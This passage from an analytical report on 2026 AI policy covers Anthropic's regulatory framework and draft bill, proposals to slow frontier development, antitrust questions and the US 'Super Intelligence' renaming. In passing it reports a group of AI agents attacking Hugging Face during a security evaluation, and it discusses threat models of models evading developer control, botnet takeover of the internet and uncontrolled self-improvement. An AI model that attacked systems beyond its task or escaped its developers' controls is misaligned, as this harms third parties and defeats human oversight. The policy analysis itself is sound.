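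The second half of the framework aims to protect society from attacks. Anthropic wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments to stockpile respirators and help water utilities and hospitals with computer security. It says many of these measures are worth taking however AI develops, and the public would pay for most of them. The framework also includes a way to report distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That would help security, but also protect Anthropic's main product from cheaper imitations.

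### The comparison with aviation

Amodei thinks AI regulation should resemble the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Aircraft are useful, but badly designed ones can kill many people, so governments do not leave the final judgement about safety to the manufacturer. This is a good reason for outside testing, and it does not depend on superintelligence.

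Anthropic's framework lets a company release a model unless the government intervenes, so a model can go on sale without any action by the agency. Aviation law is stricter on this point, because an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has approved the design.

There is a reasonable case for starting with the looser system. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces it will meet in flight, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model will escape human control. The Institute for Security and Technology made this criticism of OpenAI's June plan for federal rules, whose audits and risk evaluations relied on methods that did not yet exist. Anthropic similarly describes AI evaluation as a young discipline. If models needed a certificate before release, poor tests could keep harmless models off the market and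 certify dangerous ones.

Aviation also shows why it matters who employs the evaluators. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

### Help for workers

Anthropic's other framework covers job displacement, the distribution of capital and the social safety net, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In his essay, Amodei matches the measures to the size of the problem. Governments should start by collecting better data on which jobs AI is replacing, and could then slow the losses with wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for human work, many people would need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Amodei suggests paying for it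 with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments.

Much of this resembles OpenAI's April paper, and the early measures would also be useful under ordinary automation. Only the permanent income support depends on AI doing most work better than people. Amodei accepts that paying firms to keep staff would make the economy less efficient, but argues that AI's productivity gains would probably make up for this.

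He wrote that Anthropic intended to give the two frameworks "substantial financial backing". He did not specify an amount in his essay, though a figure of $350 million has been reported.

### The government blocks two models

The Trump administration had already taken a step towards testing with a June executive order, which called for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed the order in his essay and asked for a larger government role.

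Two days after Amodei published the essay, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. In response, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, and they did not return until 1 July. The company said the government should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process. Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government had now shown that it could block a model without those protections, and Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

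This strengthened the case for a law, whatever one thinks about superintelligence. If officials are going to block models anyway, a statute can at least require them to give reasons and allow companies to appeal. Anthropic also now had a strong commercial reason to want limits on the government's power, since it had just lost the use of its best products for more than two weeks.

### The draft bill

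On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill's main test, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

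A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. It differs from them in several ways.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Who decides | Agency or court | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
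| Evaluators | Government standards and possibly licences | Evaluators certify themselves and register with Commerce |
| State safety laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Override those on frontier AI |

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case against a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credited Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act.

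His most damaging criticism is that only Congress could tighten the rules, because under the draft Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Amodei's essay had argued that Congress is far too slow to keep up with AI, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027. A company that believes this should want a regulator that can revise its rules quickly.

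Hashim and other critics thought the government's treatment of Anthropic explained the draft. The dates only partly support this. Anthropic had listed court enforcement and limits on the agency's discretion as options on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order. The order therefore cannot have given Anthropic the idea, although it may have persuaded the company to choose the most restrictive version. The draft also would not have prevented a similar order, because it left export controls and other national security powers in place, according to Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs.

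Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's defence at length. Cimino said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. He sought a formal version of this power even though he thought officials had used it badly in the June order, doing lasting damage to America's relations with its allies.

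### A hypothetical model under the test

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company with $10 billion in revenue, builds a model called Wren. An outside evaluator finds that Wren can break into the control systems of water treatment plants. The evaluator estimates that a typical attack would make 30 people seriously ill and cause $200 million in damage. There is also a 3 per cent chance that someone would use Wren against many cities at once within a year of release and kill or seriously injure 2,000 people.

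Wren meets the condition about the source of the danger, because cyberattacks are on the list. The typical attack is too small to count, so Commerce would have to rely on the larger one. A 3 per cent chance of killing or injuring 2,000 people in the first year gives an expected toll of 60, which is above the threshold of 50. But the risk must also be imminent. A judge could reasonably decide that a 3 per cent chance spread over a year, with no known attacker, is foreseeable but not imminent, in which case Halden could release Wren.

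Even if the judge found the risk imminent, the draft would require the court to consider how a blocking order would harm Halden, its customers and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge who had just found an imminent danger to 2,000 people would almost certainly consider that harm anyway, but Halden's lawyers could point to an explicit instruction in their favour.

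Commerce would have a better chance under the June framework, which requires a "significant" risk before it can act, but not an imminent one. Aviation regulation is stricter than either. No regulator would knowingly certify an airliner with a 3 per cent chance of killing or injuring 2,000 people in its first year.

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. The figures do match those in SB 53, but California uses them mainly to decide which risks a developer must plan for and report on. A ban restricts developers more than a reporting requirement does, so it is sensible to set a somewhat higher bar for a ban. Anthropic kept the figures and made the risk harder to prove by adding the word "imminent". Mowshowitz argued that the figures had always been a compromise and should now come down, because legislators had real cases to consider, such as the July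 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a security evaluation.

### Who should write the rules

The technology journalist Brian Merchant objected to AI companies having this role at all in an October essay, *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that other critics objected to the threshold, calling the proposal autocratic and saying it let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

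The complaint about body counts is easier to answer. Neely (2026) points out in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a threshold for blocking a model does not mean smaller harms are acceptable. People who suffered those harms could still sue, and Cimino said the draft preserved state liability law. Any law that lets a government ban a product needs a rule for when a ban is justified, and a number a court can enforce is more useful than a voluntary promise.

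The best reply to Merchant is that Anthropic does not govern by sending Congress a draft, which elected representatives could rewrite or reject. Companies in every regulated industry propose laws, and Anthropic knows more than most legislators about how its models work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text.

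This reply is right about who has the legal authority, but it underestimates the advantage of writing the first draft. Neely, who gave Anthropic some credit for proposing an enforceable test, warned that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. The important choices are often in small details that a busy congressional office may miss, such as the word "imminent". Experts read this text closely after Politico published it. Anthropic had shown it to a few offices in confidence, so it would have received much less scrutiny without the leak.

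In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were already working on a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the talks included a role for federal courts. The resemblance to Anthropic's draft doesn't show who influenced whom, since Anthropic was talking to offices that worked on the subject.

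Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* (2026) supports Merchant's argument more than the threshold does. The headline relays a report by the Washington news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If that is accurate, one company's objections helped to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader supported. The headline does not specify what the disagreements were about, so Anthropic may have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one.

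Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would change the leaked draft. Cimino said the new wording would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), he also admitted that the terms overriding state law were too broad, and he promised to support five stricter principles he had set out shortly before.

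Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with the company's first response, though it may well be true. In October the spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The criticism came between the two statements and seems to have moved Anthropic closer to its own June position.

### The cost to smaller rivals

Like the Illinois law, the June framework exempts small companies, which removes the most obvious commercial motive for the proposal. Halden's $40 million competitor, for instance, would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

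Medium-sized companies could still be at a disadvantage. If a year's testing cost $20 million, a developer with revenue just above $500 million would pay almost 4 per cent of its revenue, while Halden would pay 0.2 per cent. More frequent tests would widen this gap. If they doubled the cost, the shares would be almost 8 per cent and 0.4 per cent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a state proposal for outside evaluations every four months.

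The framework would also create less new work for Anthropic than for a company starting from nothing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and the framework would require much the same documents. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar practices, so Anthropic's advantage would be over newer competitors that grew large enough for it to cover them.

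The October draft would probably make evaluations cheaper, since anyone could certify themselves as an evaluator and the companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. This would help medium-sized developers, but it would give the public much less protection.

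The exemption for small companies also creates a safety risk. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget could build a model as dangerous as Wren and release it without any outside test. The FAA requires even small manufacturers to prove that their airliners are safe to fly. Anthropic suggested that governments might later add a threshold based on what a model can do. That could bring such a developer under the rules, but the developer would then have to pay for the tests.

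## The proposal to slow frontier development, September to November 2026

Anthropic's June framework would let a government stop a dangerous model after a company had built it. On 12 September 2026, a month before the draft bill leaked, Amodei made a broader request that every leading company improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this "pacing" and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

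### Two reasons for slowing down

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He saw this starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later produced some evidence for this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That effect is large, but it does not establish an intelligence explosion, which requires each generation to speed up the next one further. The gains could instead level off after a single doubling.

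The second reason was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable group with similarly misaligned aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack is good evidence that agents can misbehave together, but the timeline of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own forecast.

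The argument from self-improvement depends much more on the transition framing than the argument from the attack does. Self-improvement is a reason to slow down only if it is leading towards systems that people cannot control, while agents that attack other companies' computers are a reason for caution even if AI never improves again. Amodei wrote that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack by a rival's agents had been its own.

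### Why not in 2023

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause. Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or cheating. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can examine. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

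This is a good answer for laboratory research. But Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI, and the public could have used that time in 2023 as well. Congress could have too, since Amodei said in June that it can take several years to pass a law.

### Evaluators, companies and China

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other steps depend on this one, because a company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too. Anthropic committed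 to this step immediately, without waiting for other companies, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei later said he meant mainly China, and that the United States should keep its export controls while negotiating.

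The plan addresses China last but depends heavily on it. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei estimated the American lead over China was rarely more than six to twelve months. If democracies alone slowed down for the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, China could use that time to catch up or overtake them. His plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or export controls strict enough to slow China down.

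### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products than competition would have given them, and the companies save some of the money they would have spent competing. A cartel that agrees to pump less oil harms its customers in a similar way.

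Good motives may not make such an agreement legal. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. One antitrust expert whose opinion appears in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

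Amodei acknowledged the problem. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he thought government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, seeking triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

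The consumers still have to show that the companies agreed to limit something. Executives can all praise a slowdown without agreeing to one, and companies can compare safety methods without discussing how fast to develop AI. But the case against the companies gets stronger as they move closer to a binding slowdown.

Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed a formal exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Many did want guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department, for example, can review a plan in advance and state whether it would challenge it. Another expert preferred direct regulation, which would avoid most of the difficulty because companies would not have to agree among themselves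 on a limit to the pace of development if the law set one.

### What Altman and Musk promised

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. In a statement reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its AI development. The company had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his old warnings about AGI, but Gibson reports no commitment from him.

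Altman had therefore promised a way to check a slowdown, but not to slow down by any particular amount. Parekh adds that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also approved within hours, but that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's chip sales. The White House accord later that month recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators.

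### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It proposed five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models. The government can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
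3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Once a model reaches set levels of capability, the government blocks its training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

These principles are much stricter than Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have let a court block a model only if the danger was imminent. Amodei also changed his position on state law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as wanting a federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

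The speed limit depends on the transition framing more than the other principles do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of it. AI companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

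*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod", the device that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is a good one, because the rule interferes little with ordinary progress and much more with the sudden jumps that worry Amodei. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company, finishes a model that would make its researchers 20 per cent faster. In a 60-day wait with the old model, they do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so Halden loses 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, Halden loses 30 days.

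Lifland, and separately Gould and Bostock, estimated the total delay if companies used waiting periods throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
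| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The AI Futures Project built the models behind all these estimates, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also describes his figures as highly uncertain. If they are about right, a 60-day wait would gain roughly a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The problem is the initial length of the wait more than the mechanism, because an agency could lengthen the wait and the fifth principle could hold some models back for longer.

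### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommended for the industry. The wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety and security work immediately. Häggström (2026) sharply criticized this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50 km/h when he should stop. After reading the sequel, he changed the proposed speed in his comparison to 85 km/h.

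Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's earlier argument for not going much further by itself, which was that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. On this view, a company can ask for a strict rule that binds everyone while imposing only a mild one on itself. The argument is reasonable, but every other company could use it too.

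The company took several other steps, which according to Parekh Amodei described as experiments and not as permanent commitments:

- It postponed pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment and security, and began to move over 100 more.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
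- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the postponement. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continues. Both may be right, because Anthropic can lose customers to a delay that hardly slows AI. The main purpose of the postponement was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Lifland's estimate does not measure either.

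These steps are better evidence of sincere belief than most of Anthropic's requests to government, because Anthropic bears the cost and its rivals need not take the same steps. Investors do not seem to have thought the cost was high, since The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day.

### Leading the race and speeding it up

Amodei has long justified building dangerous technology with what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it. In Part 2 he says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

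He then admits to a "real tension" in the race to the top. The strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull the others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

Events in autumn 2026 provide evidence that leading the field gives a developer influence over safety, and also that it speeds up development. Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators the same day. But the rapid self-improvement that alarmed Amodei was happening at Anthropic too, and the company's success gave rivals a reason to hurry. To justify leading, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence over safety outweighs the extra speed. He writes that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.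 Those sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but they don't establish that the industry is safer with Anthropic in first place than in second.

The strategy also happens to recommend what any company would want to do anyway, which is to win.

### Should the company in front set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning that competition, that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) also allows that support for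 pacing may be sincere, but adds that pacing would help the leading companies strategically.

Amodei's own words give this objection some support. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slowed down equally, the leading company would keep its lead.

Karpf's most detailed criticism is that the evaluators would lack power and independence. Bank supervisors have influence because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines, but evaluators whom a company invites have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay them, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned that much from the industry's own funders would hardly be independent, while those who earned a fifth as much would eventually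 apply to work at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies and wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. He rejected self-regulation more fully in the November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, and his second principle would give the government power to stop a company's internal training as well as its releases. The 14-day wait and the postponed training also count against the claim that every proposal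 benefits Anthropic.

But Congress has not passed any of this, and until it does, Karpf's description of the evaluators is largely accurate. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress supports what Amodei had already said, so it hardly tests METR's independence. The common industry fund Anthropic suggested in June would make evaluators less dependent on any one company but would not stop them from leaving for better-paid jobs.

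### Is slowing down enough?

Mowshowitz wants more restraint than Amodei does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's positions on state law and on keeping companies liable for harm, but rejects the premise behind them. Amodei writes that with the right choices "we can make [the risks of AI] very small". Mowshowitz calls this a belief in "operational excellence" and complains that Amodei asserts it without much argument. He says careful work solves most of the safety problems of present systems, but he does not accept that it will be enough for superintelligence.

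Amodei replies in the essay that risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a good answer to people who think the odds of disaster are fixed, but it does not settle how small the risk can become. The risk could remain high even if developers did all of these things well.

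Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", and he points out that Amodei himself admits a company in second place can still pull others up. Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He argues that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so others would continue if Anthropic stopped. This is a stronger reason for Anthropic to exist than for it to lead.

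Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is necessary. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no test for deciding this.

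## The White House accord and the renaming of AI, September 2026

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for slower development, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary safety agreement. The government adopted the industry's boldest term, but only a mild version of the safety measures that OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing.

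News reports sometimes conflated the two documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the executives' signatures as part of the order, but *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports a separate accord. The difference matters because the executives were making promises about safety, not endorsing the renaming, although the accord's title uses the new term.

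### The argument for a new name

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. Its main passage, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, claims that today's frontier systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence. According to the passage, these systems do more than imitate parts of human thought, because they help people do things that were previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. It says that as the systems improve, they represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

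This official document uses the transition framing without its usual conclusion. OpenAI had argued in April that a transition to superintelligence made existing policy inadequate, whereas Trump used a similar premise to change a name. Of the four elements that Entman found in frames, the passage has a very favourable judgement and a remedy, but the only problem it identifies is that the old term understates the technology.

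The historical part of the argument is weak. According to Stanciuc, the White House objected in a fact sheet that the name "artificial intelligence" implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the name in an ambitious 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. He and his co-authors conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and they listed self-improvement among the topics they wanted to study. They used "artificial" to mean that people had made the intelligence, not that it was fake.

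### Trump's word or the industry's?

Trump seems to have understood "artificial" in the second sense. He announced the change on 22 September, the day he addressed the United Nations General Assembly (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). According to Stanciuc, Trump argued in his speech that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

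The losing option, "superior intelligence", is good evidence that Trump wanted a flattering name without the word "artificial". Both options fit that aim, but AI companies do not use "superior intelligence" for a stage of development, so someone trying to adopt their forecast would hardly have offered it. Trump had also ordered agencies to rename the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense, so he did not need a company's encouragement to rename something. On 4 December he was still giving the same reason, in remarks that Giella quotes: "It's not artificial, it's super."

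The companies' use of the word "superintelligence" did contribute to the renaming. Trump added that "people are calling it that", and the most prominent of them worked in the industry. Zuckerberg had written in 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, and OpenAI had built its April paper around the word. The order's language about improving capabilities and a new era also resembles the companies' argument, though officials may have written it to justify a choice Trump had already made. The executives' meeting at the White House on 29 September cannot have given him the idea, because he had announced it a week earlier.

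The most likely explanation is that the industry brought the word into use and Trump made it official because he dislikes "artificial". A new name for AI was not among the main requests in OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy papers, and Amodei prefers "powerful AI".

The name could still help the companies, since it is free praise for their products. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, but also warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list many dangers in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is limited evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Still,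 the order's stated reasons leave out such risks. Trump came closer to acknowledging them on 4 December, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### A new name for the same legal category

The order applies to new letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term unless officials or Congress change them.

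The order also takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the legal definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that recommends films therefore counts as Super Intelligence, although it meets no technical definition of superintelligence. A lawyer could argue that a real superintelligence would fall outside the definition if it chose its own objectives.

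Keeping the old definition avoided a practical problem. Federal research programmes and standards work depend on laws that use the term "artificial intelligence". A president can tell agencies which words to use in a press release, but only Congress can amend those laws. If the order had given SI a different meaning, agencies would have had to work out whether each programme still covered the same technology. Keeping the definition also meant that the "new era" covered the same systems as before.

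The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a more permanent definition. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, Kratsios had to submit draft legislation on a federal definition of Super Intelligence, possible changes to the laws that refer to AI, and any further executive action that might be appropriate. On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the official one. A proposal from Kratsios could not have replaced it without a vote in Congress.

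Congress would have to decide whether to change only the term "artificial intelligence" or also what it covers. Substituting "Super Intelligence" throughout federal law would be tedious but mostly harmless. A narrower definition, limited to the most powerful models, could be more useful for a safety law. But if it replaced the present definition everywhere, some research programmes and rules might no longer cover ordinary systems. The safest approach would be to define the most powerful systems separately and leave the definition of AI unchanged.

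Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants to use the term in roughly this way. In a post that Giella quotes, he guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". His party will control Congress by then, so his prediction carries some weight, though he cannot guarantee how other members will speak.

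### How officials use the term

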